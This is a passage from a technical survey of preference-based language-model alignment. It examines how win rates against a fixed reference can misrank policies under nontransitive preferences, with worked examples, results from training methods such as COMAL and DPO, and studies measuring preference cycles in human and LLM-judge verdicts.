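A stronger condition, strong stochastic transitivity, makes the ranking reliable. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A's win rate against C is at least as high as each of the other two win rates. A policy then wins at least half its matches against any policy with a lower score. If it also beats the reference, its exploitability is at most w* − ½. But when two policies both score 95%, one could still beat the other in 95% of their matches.

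### Policies that mix responses

So far each policy has given one response to one prompt. But language models sample their responses, and benchmarks average over hundreds of prompts. Averaging over responses or prompts can break the subtraction rule even when the judge ranks individual responses perfectly.

Munos and colleagues illustrate this with a version of a classic puzzle about dice. There are nine responses, numbered 1 to 9, and the judge always prefers the higher number. Three policies each choose at random from three responses:

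- first policy: {2, 4, 9}
- second policy: {1, 6, 8}
- third policy: {3, 5, 7}

The first policy beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, because its 2 and 4 each beat the second's 1, and its 9 beats all three of the second's responses. The second also beats the third with probability 5/9, as does the third against the first. Preferences between the policies are therefore cyclic, even though preferences between individual responses are transitive. With the third policy as the reference, the second has a higher win rate (55.6%) than the first (44.4%), although the first beats the second when they are compared directly.

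This cycle does not affect the equilibrium. The 9 beats every other response and ties with itself, so a policy that always gives it is the best response to every opponent and the von Neumann winner. That policy scores 100% against the second and third policies but 83.3% against the first, which also gives the 9 a third of the time. The first policy has an exploitability of one third, and the other two have the maximum of one half. A cycle among trained models therefore does not prove that an equilibrium policy has to randomize.

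*On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) reports that when the judge ranks individual responses consistently, the lowest win rate in a cycle where each of three policies beats the next can be at most 61.8%. The limit is two thirds for four policies and approaches 75% for longer cycles.

Errors in ranking can be much larger than this, because they do not require a cycle. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand also give a condition, due to Trybula, for which combinations of three win rates are possible. It implies that a policy scoring 90% can beat one scoring 95% as much as 94.7% of the time. One way to reach this limit uses five responses, ranked from 1 (worst) to 5 (best):

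- R gives response 2 with probability 95% and response 5 otherwise.
- B always gives response 3, so it scores 95%.
- A gives response 4 with probability 18/19 and response 1 otherwise, so it scores 18/19 × 95%, or 90%.

A beats B whenever it gives response 4, which is 94.7% of the time.

Averaging over prompts can also produce a cycle. Suppose there are three equally common prompts, and the numbers for each dice policy are now the quality of its answers to the first, second and third prompt. Each policy then beats the next on two prompts out of three. A policy receives the prompt as input, so it can give the best answer to each one and avoid this cycle. It cannot avoid the earlier cycle among three groups of people in the same way, because its input does not identify who will judge the answer.

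Averaging log-odds instead of win rates would restore the subtraction rule. Zhang and Ranganath note that under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy's average log-odds against R equal its average quality score minus a constant. Subtracting one policy's average log-odds from another's cancels the constant and leaves the difference in their average quality scores. However, a higher average quality score does not guarantee more wins. In another of Munos and colleagues' examples, the responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ have quality scores of 0, ln 9 and ln 2, and only policies that give y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂ are allowed. A mixture of two thirds y₁ and one third y₂ has an average quality score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for "always y₃", but loses to "always y₃" 50.5% of the time.

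In the same example, the ranking of these two policies depends on the reference. "Always y₃" has the higher win rate against y₁ (66.7% to 63.3%), but the mixture has the higher win rate against y₂ (23.3% to 18.2%). "Always y₂" would beat both policies, so the disagreement matters only if the allowed policies exclude it, which could happen because of limits on what a network can learn.

### Nearly transitive preferences

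Real preferences may come close to the Bradley-Terry model without fitting it exactly. Return to one prompt and one response per policy, and suppose that for every pair of responses i and j

logit P(i ≻ j) = s_i − s_j + e_ij, where |e_ij| ≤ ε

The error in the predicted head-to-head result is then

logit P(A ≻ B) − [logit P(A ≻ R) − logit P(B ≻ R)] = e_AB − e_AR + e_BR

Each of the three terms can be as large as ε, so the prediction can be off by 3ε. If ε is 0.2, a single error can move an even match only to 55%, but the three together can reach 0.6, which is enough for two policies with identical scores to split their matches 65 to 35.

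A higher score guarantees a head-to-head win only if the two scores differ by more than 3ε in log-odds. With ε at 0.2, a policy is guaranteed to beat one that scores 50% only if it scores above about 64.6%, and to beat one that scores 90% only if it scores above about 94.3%.

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on exploitability:

Exploitability ≤ logistic( logit w* − logit w + 3ε ) − ½

where the logistic function converts log-odds back into a probability. For a policy that reaches the ceiling, with ε at 0.2, the bound is about 0.15. This is a real guarantee of the kind that cyclic preferences rule out, but it requires knowing both w* and a limit on ε that covers responses nobody has tested.

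Three win rates are enough to estimate a minimum for ε. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for A against B, B against R and R against A sum to zero because the quality scores cancel. In general, ε must be at least a third of the sum's absolute value. For the earlier three-response game with win rates of 90%, 90% and 80%, this minimum is 1.93, so that game is far from transitive. For the three dice policies, it is 0.22. Averages over policies can therefore depart from the Bradley-Terry model by this much even when the judge ranks every response perfectly.

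### Checking the assumptions

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied the subtraction rule to real models on AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under the rule, GPT-4 Turbo should also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The gap is about 0.19 in log-odds, so ε is at least 0.06 for these three models. Because the win rates are averages over prompts, the gap could come from the judge's preferences on single prompts, from the averaging, or from both.

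Each conclusion a defender might draw from a score needs a different test:

| Conclusion | Assumption | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Any response that beats the policy also beats R | Transitive preferences between responses | Repeated verdicts on every pair in a set of responses to one prompt |
| The policy with the higher score does not lose the head-to-head match | Strong stochastic transitivity, one response per policy | The same verdicts, with enough repeats to compare margins |
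| Two scores determine the head-to-head win rate | Bradley-Terry model, one response per policy | The sum of log-odds around each loop of three responses |
| Two average scores determine it | The subtraction rule also holds for averages over prompts and sampled responses | Direct matches between the two policies |
| The score determines exploitability | Bradley-Terry model and a known w* | A search for better responses, which can raise the estimate of w* but cannot show that it is final |

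Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected comparisons between all pairs of 22 models, which could test the fourth assumption on a large scale. Whichever model is the reference, the other 21 models' scores against it predict the 210 head-to-head results among them, and the data contain the actual results from five judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that reliably distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even match takes 617 verdicts that are not ties, so their 750 prompts are enough for a direct match if ties are uncommon.

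Their data have only one verdict per judge for each pair of answers, too few to test the assumptions about single responses. Estimating one pair's log-odds with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 100 independent verdicts if the true win rate is 50%, and about 2,500 if it is 99%.

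## Experiments in which the preference oracle is known

In some experiments the same known preference function trains the policies and judges them, so a mismatch between training oracle and judge cannot distort the results. Liu and colleagues tested COMAL this way on the three-response game, where exploitability can be computed, and on language models, where they could only run matches between trained models.

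### Five training methods on the three-response game

In this game, b usually beats a, c usually beats b, and a usually beats c, so a policy has to mix all three to prevent any opponent from beating it more than half the time. All five methods started from the same mixture.

Iterative DPO does not converge. It repeatedly applies direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and assumes a Bradley-Terry model. Each round moves the policy almost entirely onto one response. New comparisons then favour whichever response beats that one, so the next round moves the policy there. If the run were stopped at b, the policy would have a 90% win rate against the reference a, despite being one of the most exploitable policies in the game.

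Iterative IPO (identity preference optimization) drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it cycles too, as does the similar SPPO (self-play preference optimization). Both methods in effect multiply the probability of each response y by exp(η · P(y ≻ π)), where π is the current policy and η is a step size, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. This favours whatever beats the current policy, yet in this game it moves the policy away from the equilibrium π*. One step changes the divergence by

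KL(π* ‖ next) − KL(π* ‖ π) = ln E[ exp(η · P(y ≻ π)) ] − η/2, with y from π

The term η/2 appears because π* wins half the time against every policy in this game. The average of P(y ≻ π) over π's own responses is also one half, and the logarithm of an average exponential is at least the average exponent. The right-hand side is therefore never negative, and for policies that give all three responses some probability, it is positive everywhere except at equilibrium. The average of all the policies in the run converges to the equilibrium, but developers normally deploy the last policy.

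INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization) adds a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty stops the cycling, but INPO converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, which has an exploitability of about 0.03 in the original game.

COMAL uses INPO to solve the penalized game, then repeats with the penalty measured from that solution. If a round ends with the same policy it started from, the penalty exerts no pull on that policy, so if the policy still gives every response some probability, it must be an equilibrium of the original game. After 200 rounds of 25 steps each, the gap fell to around 10⁻¹¹.

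Liu and colleagues also prove that COMAL converges and that no exact round increases KL(π* ‖ π). The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting policy can produce. The three-response game meets this condition, but a language model's game almost certainly does not. The starting model can produce gibberish, and every equilibrium policy assigns zero probability to a response that does worse than some other response against every opponent. COMAL may still work on language models, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

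### The same methods on Llama 3

For the larger experiment, the starting policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the training prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 instructions. Each training iteration used about 10,000 of them. The current model wrote five answers to each instruction, and the oracle picked the best and the worst as a training pair. The oracle averages two Bradley-Terry models:

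P(y ≻ y') = ½ · logistic( r₁(y) − r₁(y') ) + ½ · logistic( r₂(y) − r₂(y') )

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores from two published reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. The same oracle then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval's instructions. Each reported percentage corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 805.

DPO and IPO each made a single pass through the data. The table shows Iter-IPO and INPO at their best checkpoints, after six iterations, because both deteriorated quickly afterwards. The versions marked L used a stronger penalty and ran for 18 iterations. COMAL also ran for 18 iterations and reset its penalty every six. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts on which the row model beat the column model, and the columns run from the weakest opponent to the strongest.

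| | Starting model | INPO-L | IPO | DPO | INPO | Iter-IPO-L | Iter-IPO | COMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IPO** | 93.04 | 83.23 | 50 | 47.20 | 25.22 | 28.20 | 20.75 | 21.61 |
| **DPO** | 92.42 | 81.49 | 52.80 | 50 | 26.46 | 28.57 | 21.37 | 21.37 |
| **INPO** | 92.92 | 87.20 | 74.78 | 73.54 | 50 | 47.08 | 46.21 | 35.78 |
| **Iter-IPO** | 94.16 | 89.19 | 79.25 | 78.63 | 53.79 | 50.68 | 50 | 39.75 |
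| **COMAL** | 90.43 | 86.09 | 78.39 | 78.63 | 64.22 | 62.98 | 60.25 | 50 |

COMAL beats every other model in the table, but its score against the starting model is the lowest of the five rows. Its rank improves as the opponent gets stronger, from third against INPO-L to second against IPO, joint first against DPO and first against the three strongest rivals.

COMAL's first six iterations follow the same procedure as INPO with the same penalty, so the INPO model is in effect an early version of COMAL. Twelve more iterations produced a model that beat the INPO model 64% of the time, while the score against the starting model fell from 92.9% to 90.4%. A developer who watched only that score might have stopped training at the sixth iteration.

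### Sampling error

COMAL lost to the starting model on 77 prompts, DPO on 61, INPO on 57, IPO on 56 and Iter-IPO on 47. Each score has a standard error of about one point. The uncertainty in the difference between two scores depends on how often both models lose on the same prompts, which the table does not show. Even if they never do, which makes the difference least certain, COMAL's 30 extra losses compared with Iter-IPO amount to 2.7 standard errors. The same calculation gives 1.8 for IPO, 1.7 for INPO and 1.4 for DPO. COMAL's score is therefore probably lower than Iter-IPO's, but chance could explain why it scored below the other three.

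The head-to-head results are much clearer. COMAL's 60.25% win rate against Iter-IPO has a standard error of 1.7 points, so it is almost six standard errors above an even match. But none of these figures accounts for variation between training runs, and the table has only one model for each version of a method.

Subtracting log-odds, as the Bradley-Terry model allows, turns the scores against the starting model into predictions for COMAL's other matches.

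| Opponent | Opponent's score against the starting model | Predicted win rate for COMAL | Measured win rate for COMAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.4% | 43.7% | 78.6% |
| INPO | 92.9% | 41.9% | 64.2% |
| IPO | 93.0% | 41.4% | 78.4% |
| Iter-IPO | 94.2% | 37.0% | 60.2% |

The predictions are off by 22 to 37 points, but their sampling error is only four or five points. The same rule was off by about four points for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4o as the reference.

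### A reversal without a cycle

Every result in the table fits a single ranking, so the table shows no sign that cyclic preferences are to blame. From best to worst, the ranking is COMAL, Iter-IPO, Iter-IPO-L, INPO, DPO, IPO, INPO-L and the starting model.

The oracle cannot produce a cycle between individual responses either. It prefers y to y' when the two logistic terms add up to more than one. Since logistic(−d) = 1 − logistic(d), this happens exactly when

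r₁(y) + r₂(y) > r₁(y') + r₂(y')

so the preferred response is always the one with the higher total score. Liu and colleagues chose a mixture to imitate the diversity of human preferences, and they show in an appendix that mixing two Bradley-Terry models can create a cycle. However, their example of a cycle gives the two models weights of 0.6 and 0.4, whereas the experiment used equal weights.

An equal mixture can still depart from the Bradley-Terry model. In another of their examples, A beats B and B beats C 57.5% of the time each, but A beats C only 55.1% of the time. These preferences are transitive but not strongly transitive. A lack of strong transitivity can make a fixed reference rank two policies wrongly, as can averaging over prompts and sampled answers.

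The reversal in this experiment could arise if COMAL wrote poor answers to about one prompt in ten and better answers than Iter-IPO to most of the others. COMAL beat the starting model on 728 prompts. If it beat Iter-IPO on two thirds of those and lost on the other 77 prompts, it would win 60% of its comparisons with Iter-IPO. Once scores against the starting model pass 90%, they mostly reflect how often a model writes poor answers, and improving good answers barely changes them. Confirming this explanation would require the results for each prompt, not just the published totals.

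### Opponents missing from the table

The lowest entry in each row gives a lower bound on exploitability of about 0.29 for IPO and DPO, 0.14 for INPO and 0.10 for Iter-IPO. COMAL's lower bound is zero because no model in the table beats it, so its exploitability remains unknown. All eight models share a starting model, a set of training instructions and an oracle, and none was trained specifically to beat COMAL.

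Best-of-n sampling gives an opponent that would beat COMAL. If the answer with the higher total score always wins and ties are rare, the best of four COMAL answers beats a single one 80% of the time, so COMAL's exploitability is at least 0.3. If the win rate is computed from the oracle's probabilities instead of its verdicts, the advantage is smaller but still positive. This opponent uses only answers that COMAL can produce, so it is available even in a game restricted to the starting model's possible responses.

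The other trained models have the same weakness as long as their answers vary. With this oracle, a von Neumann winner must always give an answer with the highest possible total score. COMAL is probably closer to that than the competing models, but beating seven related models is a much weaker result than winning at least half the time against every possible opponent.

Another explanation for COMAL's lead is that it trained for three times as many iterations as the Iter-IPO and INPO models in the table, and kept improving while they deteriorated. The head-to-head results show that COMAL used the extra training well, but not how much of its improvement came from approaching an equilibrium.

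### Results with other starting models

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and the same oracle. All five trained models scored between 90.7% and 91.7% against the starting model, too close to rank. COMAL and DPO both scored 90.68%, but COMAL won 79.5% of their direct comparisons. COMAL also beat Iter-IPO 56.9% of the time and INPO 57.9%.

An experiment with the smaller Qwen2-1.5B is a better test of whether rankings can also reverse at lower scores. Its oracle was a single model that reads both answers together, so its preferences could in principle be cyclic. Among each method's best checkpoints, INPO with the stronger penalty had the highest score against the starting model, at 77.0%, followed by COMAL at 74.5% and INPO with the weaker penalty at 73.7%. However, INPO with the stronger penalty lost to both, winning 44.8% of its comparisons with COMAL and 46.2% with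 the other INPO version.

The order reverses again, but the differences in score are less than two standard errors, even before allowing for the choice of checkpoints. At the last checkpoints, COMAL had the highest score and also won every match. So these experiments give good evidence that high scores can hide large differences between models, but only weak evidence that rankings reverse well below the ceiling.

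### Gaps and win rates in other alignment papers

The most direct evidence would be a plot showing the same policies' exploitability and their win rates against a fixed reference. The small game comes closest, because anyone can calculate both quantities for it. Two other papers on equilibrium methods measure a gap in small games and win rates for language models, but neither measures both for the same language model.

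Tiapkin and colleagues tested NashMP, a method based on an algorithm called mirror prox, on random games with 100 possible responses. For each game they built a matrix A from random factors and set

P(y ≻ y') = logistic( A(y, y') − A(y', y) )

which in general does not fit a Bradley-Terry model. A small neural network received a description of each game and had to output a policy for it. They plotted the shortfall against the worst opponent over runs of 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 steps, averaged over ten random seeds. NashMP took the lead after about 1,000 steps, and its advantage grew in the longer runs. Online DPO diverged. EGPO, a related method that also takes two steps per update, was not stable enough when a neural network represented the policy, despite its strong guarantees for exact updates.

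They then trained language models from Gemma-2-2B and compared them on 5,000 prompts. The results are the main counterexample to the COMAL reversal. NashMP had the highest score against the starting model, at 87.2%, and also beat all four rivals head-to-head. The rest of the ranking by score agreed with the head-to-head results, except for two models that were statistically tied when compared directly. Subtracting the log-odds of two models' scores predicts their head-to-head result to within four points in all ten pairings.

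Several differences between the experiments could explain why the rule works much better here. The models were trained for only about 470 updates, and their scores ranged from 80% to 87%. The judge was a larger model than the training oracle, though both learned from the same preference data. Tiapkin and colleagues also shortlisted the settings for each method by their win rate against the starting model under the final judge, so that score is a less independent measurement than the matches between trained models. But the result shows that a ranking against a fixed reference can be accurate for models trained to find an equilibrium.

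Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, tested a method that, like COMAL, periodically resets the policy used in the penalty. They plotted the duality gap for Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which standard reinforcement learning methods failed to settle near equilibrium. For language models, they instead reported win rates against the starting model on safety questions, judged by GPT-4o. With ties counted as half a win, the rate rose from 65% to 80% to 85% over three rounds of training. These percentages are consistent with a test of 83 questions, which would give the last figure a standard error of about 3.5 points.

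Wang and colleagues also trained a version without self-play, which reached only 57%, and they attribute this to overfitting to the opponent. But that opponent was presumably the starting model, and a policy overfitted to it should do well when tested against it. Without self-play, the penalty would also have kept tying the policy to the starting model, which could explain the poor result just as well.

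### Games with a measurable best response

Researchers working on board and card games have compared the two quantities more directly, because they can often calculate or train a strong opponent for a particular policy. *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI* (St-Pierre, Hoock and colleagues, 2016) made this comparison using programs that make random choices during play. Fixing the random seed makes such a program deterministic, and different seeds give players of different strength.

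For Go on a small board, 32 seeds of GNU Go played one another. One player then always used the seed with the best average result, and another drew its seed at random from the equilibrium of the 32-by-32 table of results. The best single seed won 62% of its games against the original program, slightly more than the equilibrium mixture did. Theoretically, this is expected, since the single seed is a best response to an opponent that picks seeds at random.

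The comparison reversed when the opponent could play repeatedly and learn which seed to use. Within 128 games, it learned to win every game against any single seed. The player with a 62% win rate against the fixed reference therefore had the maximum exploitability of one half. Against the equilibrium mixture, the learner did only about as well as optimal play guarantees. The same pattern appeared in chess, Havannah and a simplified version of Batoo. But the learner could choose only among seeds of the same program, so the experiment does not show that the mixture would resist exploitation by a different program.

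Language models that sample their answers are harder to exploit this way, since an opponent cannot replay a memorized game. The experiment still clearly shows that optimizing against one fixed opponent can worsen performance against another.

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, also tested performance and exploitability separately. Their program, SearchBot, averaged 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people, compared with an average score of 14.3% in a seven-player game. To look for weaknesses, they had an expert play it repeatedly and built a bot that calculates a best response to the policy they had trained on human games. They report that SearchBot was far less exploitable than earlier programs and that the expert could not exploit it. With seven players, though, an equilibrium no longer guarantees an average score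 against every combination of opponents, so the experiment is relevant to two-player preference games only as an example of how to test.

The best recent evidence in favour of fixed references comes from *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a new equilibrium method of the same name with four earlier ones in seven two-player games. The paper calculated exploitability exactly in the four smallest games, which range from Kuhn poker to hidden-information versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe. NashPG matched the other methods in Kuhn poker and did as well or better in the other three.

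Exploitability could not be calculated exactly for Liar's Dice, Battleship and no-limit Texas hold'em. For each policy in these games, the researchers trained a new opponent for 10,000 updates solely to beat it. The opponent's success gives a lower bound on exploitability, because training may not find the best response. They also played each earlier method's final policy against NashPG for 1,024 games, and repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

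These matches amount to a benchmark with NashPG as the fixed reference. NashPG had a positive average payoff against every opponent, but its leads over magnetic mirror descent in Liar's Dice and Battleship were within one standard deviation of zero. Yu and colleagues report that the methods ranked in broadly the same order in these matches as they did by approximate exploitability.

In these games, testing policies against a strong fixed opponent ranked them in roughly the same order as searching for each policy's weaknesses. This agreement covers only five methods and three games, and it could partly reflect trained opponents that missed the same weaknesses as NashPG. Magnetic mirror descent nearly tied with NashPG but may still be easier to exploit, since even a highly exploitable policy can tie with an exact equilibrium, as "always b" does in the three-response game.

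## Measured cycles in human and model preferences

In the three-response game, a policy can have a 90% win rate and still be as exploitable as possible, because the preferences are cyclic. How much this matters in practice depends on whether real judges have cyclic preferences and how large the margins are. It also depends on whether a cycle occurs among the answers to one prompt or only among models' average win rates, because a policy may be able to avoid the second kind by choosing its answers prompt by prompt.

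### Groups and individuals

A group can have cyclic preferences even when every member has a consistent ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three benchmark metrics act as the voters. On formal logic questions, accuracy ranks GPT-4 first, then Qwen1.5, then GPT-3.5. Speed ranks Qwen1.5 first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, and brevity ranks GPT-3.5 first, then GPT-4, then Qwen1.5. Two of the three metrics therefore rank GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, two rank Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and two rank GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. The paper reports such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects, found by searching through sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics.

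One person who weighs several qualities can also have cyclic preferences. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between pairs of hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen made cyclic choices, as they would if they had always preferred the partner who was better on two of the three qualities.

Amos Tversky found in 1969 that a person's preferences can remain cyclic when the same choices are repeated. Participants chose between pairs from a series of gambles in which each slightly larger prize came with a slightly lower chance of winning. Several took the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the series, because the chances looked almost the same, but took the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Tversky showed them each pair 20 times, so the pattern was not a one-time mistake. But he had picked the eight participants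 from 18 because a preliminary session suggested that they would choose this way, so the experiment does not show how common such cycles are.

### Small panels and many responses

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that the probability of a cycle in majority preferences approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses to a prompt grows. They assume that each response has a positive weight and that at least three people rank the responses. Each person ranks from the top down, picking each response from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight.

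Voting theorists call a response that beats every other response a Condorcet winner. If one exists, cycles among the other responses do not affect the equilibrium. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows. With three people it falls roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it. Without a Condorcet winner, and barring ties, every equilibrium policy must randomize.

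These results apply to small panels, though. Under the same ranking rule, a randomly chosen person ranks y above y' with probability w/(w + w'), where w and w' are the weights of y and y'. This is the Bradley-Terry model, so the preferences contain no cycles if P(y ≻ y' | x) means the share of a very large population that prefers y. The theorem's cycles appear because a majority of a few people decides each comparison, and that majority often differs from the population's. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect cycles when a small, fixed group of annotators labels a prompt, but it is not evidence that the wider population has cyclic preferences.

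### Human votes on model outputs

Few studies have looked for cycles directly in people's judgments of model outputs. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, checked win rates from Chatbot Arena votes. Among vision models, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of the eight text-to-image models also formed a cycle, with win rates of 52%, 52% and 51%. They found no cycles among the five text models or the search models.

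These are raw win rates, with no test of whether they differ from 50%. A measured 52% is two standard errors above 50% with about 2,500 votes on the pair, and a measured 51% needs about 10,000. Even if the text-to-image cycle is real, it has little effect on exploitability, because each of the three models loses to the next by no more than two points. The cycle implies that the ε in the earlier 3ε bound is at least 0.07.

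A different model in the same table beat each of the other seven at least 60% of the time. Gharat and colleagues found a Condorcet winner in every dataset they checked, including three other collections of text, image and video comparisons. Among the tested models, that winner is also the von Neumann winner, even if the models below it form cycles. Strong stochastic transitivity is the condition that makes a ranking against a fixed reference reliable. It failed in all four Arena tables, although sampling error alone can easily produce small violations.

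Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether Arena votes contain more cyclic structure than chance would produce, using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models with at least 100 votes per pair. Xing split the log-odds into a part that one score per model can explain and a remainder, which appears as nonzero sums around loops of models. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in data simulated from the Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.008). No single triangle of models stood out. The evidence was weaker when ties counted as half wins (p = 0.06).

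A nonzero sum of log-odds around a loop rules out the Bradley-Terry model, but it can occur without a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A much larger study, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), points to a departure from Bradley-Terry that is not cyclic. It analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that related models have more lopsided results against each other than their scores imply. Llama 3 70B, for instance, won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the difference in scores. Multiplying log-odds by a positive number does not change which model wins more often, so this effect cannot create a cycle.

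Bakshi and colleagues also fitted more flexible models of the votes, including one that allows cycles. These reduced the prediction error on held-out votes by at most about 0.02%, and predicted worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs of language models missing from the training data. Any cycles between whole language models in Arena votes are too small or too rare to help predict the next vote.

Relatedness can still cause a fixed-reference benchmark to rank models in the wrong order. Suppose that model B scores 0.5 above the reference model, and that A, a newer version of the reference model, scores 0.4 above it. B wins 62.2% of its comparisons with the reference. Because A is related to the reference, the multiplier of 1.37 raises its log-odds from 0.4 to 0.55, and it wins 63.4%. A therefore ranks first, although B would beat A 52.5% of the time if the two are unrelated.

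Arena win rates average over prompts, so they provide little evidence about cycles among the answers to one prompt. Feng and colleagues studied individual prompts by having 20 graduate students compare six answers to each of 50 questions. Every pair was shown in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question. They counted how many verdicts would have to change to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The average was 2.2 when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 6.5 when one model had written all six.

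Most of those changes come from contradictory verdicts on the same pair, not from cycles. Each contradiction requires at least one verdict to change. The rate of these contradictions accounts for almost all of the 2.2 changes on the easy questions and 5.0 of the 6.5 on the hard ones. The remaining 1.5 changes come from conflicts between different pairs. Even these could reflect disagreement between students who are each consistent, because different students judged the two orders of a pair. Subtracting the contradictions in the same way leaves between 0.2 and 0.9 changes for the 13 language models that Feng and colleagues tested on hard questions.

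Some of the cyclic data in the literature is artificial. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) includes a test set of cyclic preferences, but its cycles come from switching the criterion between comparisons, for example from honesty to helpfulness. A preference model that reproduces them can represent cycles, but the test is not evidence that people's overall choices are cyclic.

### Cycles in AlpacaEval verdicts

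Xu and colleagues measured cycles on AlpacaEval, using the published answers of 20 models. The judges were GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature zero. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and its preference was the average of the four results. The table shows how often the averaged preferences among three models were intransitive on a prompt.

| Models, from strongest to weakest | Gaps between neighbours | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
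|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | Large, large | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | Large, small | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | Small, large | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | Small, small | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo produced cycles at close to the chance rate, which is 25% of prompts for a judge that tosses a coin for each pair. GPT-4 Turbo was far more consistent, and produced about twice as many cycles among three similar models as among three very different ones. Xu and colleagues also measured how far the preference for each pair deviated from the Bradley-Terry model's prediction based on the other two pairs. For GPT-4 Turbo, this deviation was again largest for the three similar models.

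Part of the inconsistency comes from position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. On more than 96% of prompts, swapping the answers reversed GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference on at least one of the three pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences reversed much less often, and its cycles were concentrated on the prompts where they did. Averaging over both orders, instead of assigning the order at random, reduced GPT-4 Turbo's rate of cycles by 17% to 44%. But some cycles remained even on prompts where all three preferences stayed the same after the swap, so position bias does not explain all of them. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. Allowing it to declare ties increased both.

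Xu and colleagues found no three-way cycles between whole models among the 20 they compared when they averaged the results from both presentation orders. A few appeared when they assigned the order at random and made a single call per comparison.

Even milder departures from the Bradley-Terry model, like the four-point gap for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were enough to change rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each one as the reference in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same rank every time, and on average two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models. Some of the changes in rank are probably due to sampling error among models with nearly equal scores.

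Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other and a Bradley-Terry fit turns all the results into one ranking. With length control, this raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%, and the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%. (A cheaper tournament that chooses about log₂ M opponents for each new model in a pool of M did almost as well.)

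The Kendall correlation depends only on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, so it converts into a count of pairs. Of the 190 pairs among twenty models, length control alone reduced the number ordered differently from Arena from 35 to 17, and the round-robin reduced it further to 13. Relying on a single reference model therefore reduced agreement with Arena much less than the judge's bias toward long answers did. Agreement with Arena does not measure exploitability, however, and the Bradley-Terry fit would hide a cycle even if the tournament had found one.

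### Few cyclic triples, many affected documents

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted cycles document by document. Four judge models compared eight systems' summaries of each of 30 documents, judging every pair three times. For coherence, the average share of cyclic triples ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3.1 70B to 4.1% for Mistral Small 3.1. Yet between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. Including the other criteria (consistency, fluency and relevance) widens that range to 33–67%.

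The two sets of figures are compatible because eight summaries make 56 triples, so a rate of 0.8% means almost one cycle for every two documents. More answers make more triples, and a language model can choose among vastly more than eight answers, so most prompts probably have a cycle among the possible responses. The rate among triples is weak evidence of whether those cycles involve the best responses, which are the ones that matter for equilibrium.

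The cycles were also unevenly spread across documents. On one document, 17 of Mistral Small's 56 triples were cyclic. Coin tosses would give 14 on average, and the maximum for eight options is 20, so the model's choices on that document seem to provide no usable ranking.

### Noise or stable cycles

The preference function is a probability, so a cycle in one set of verdicts need not be a cycle in the preference function. Take a judge that prefers A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 70% of the time. These preferences are transitive. But if the judge gives one verdict on each pair, the chance of a cycle is

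0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.22

A judge with transitive preferences could still produce a cycle on 22% of prompts. An equilibrium policy has to randomize only if a cycle persists in the long-run averages.

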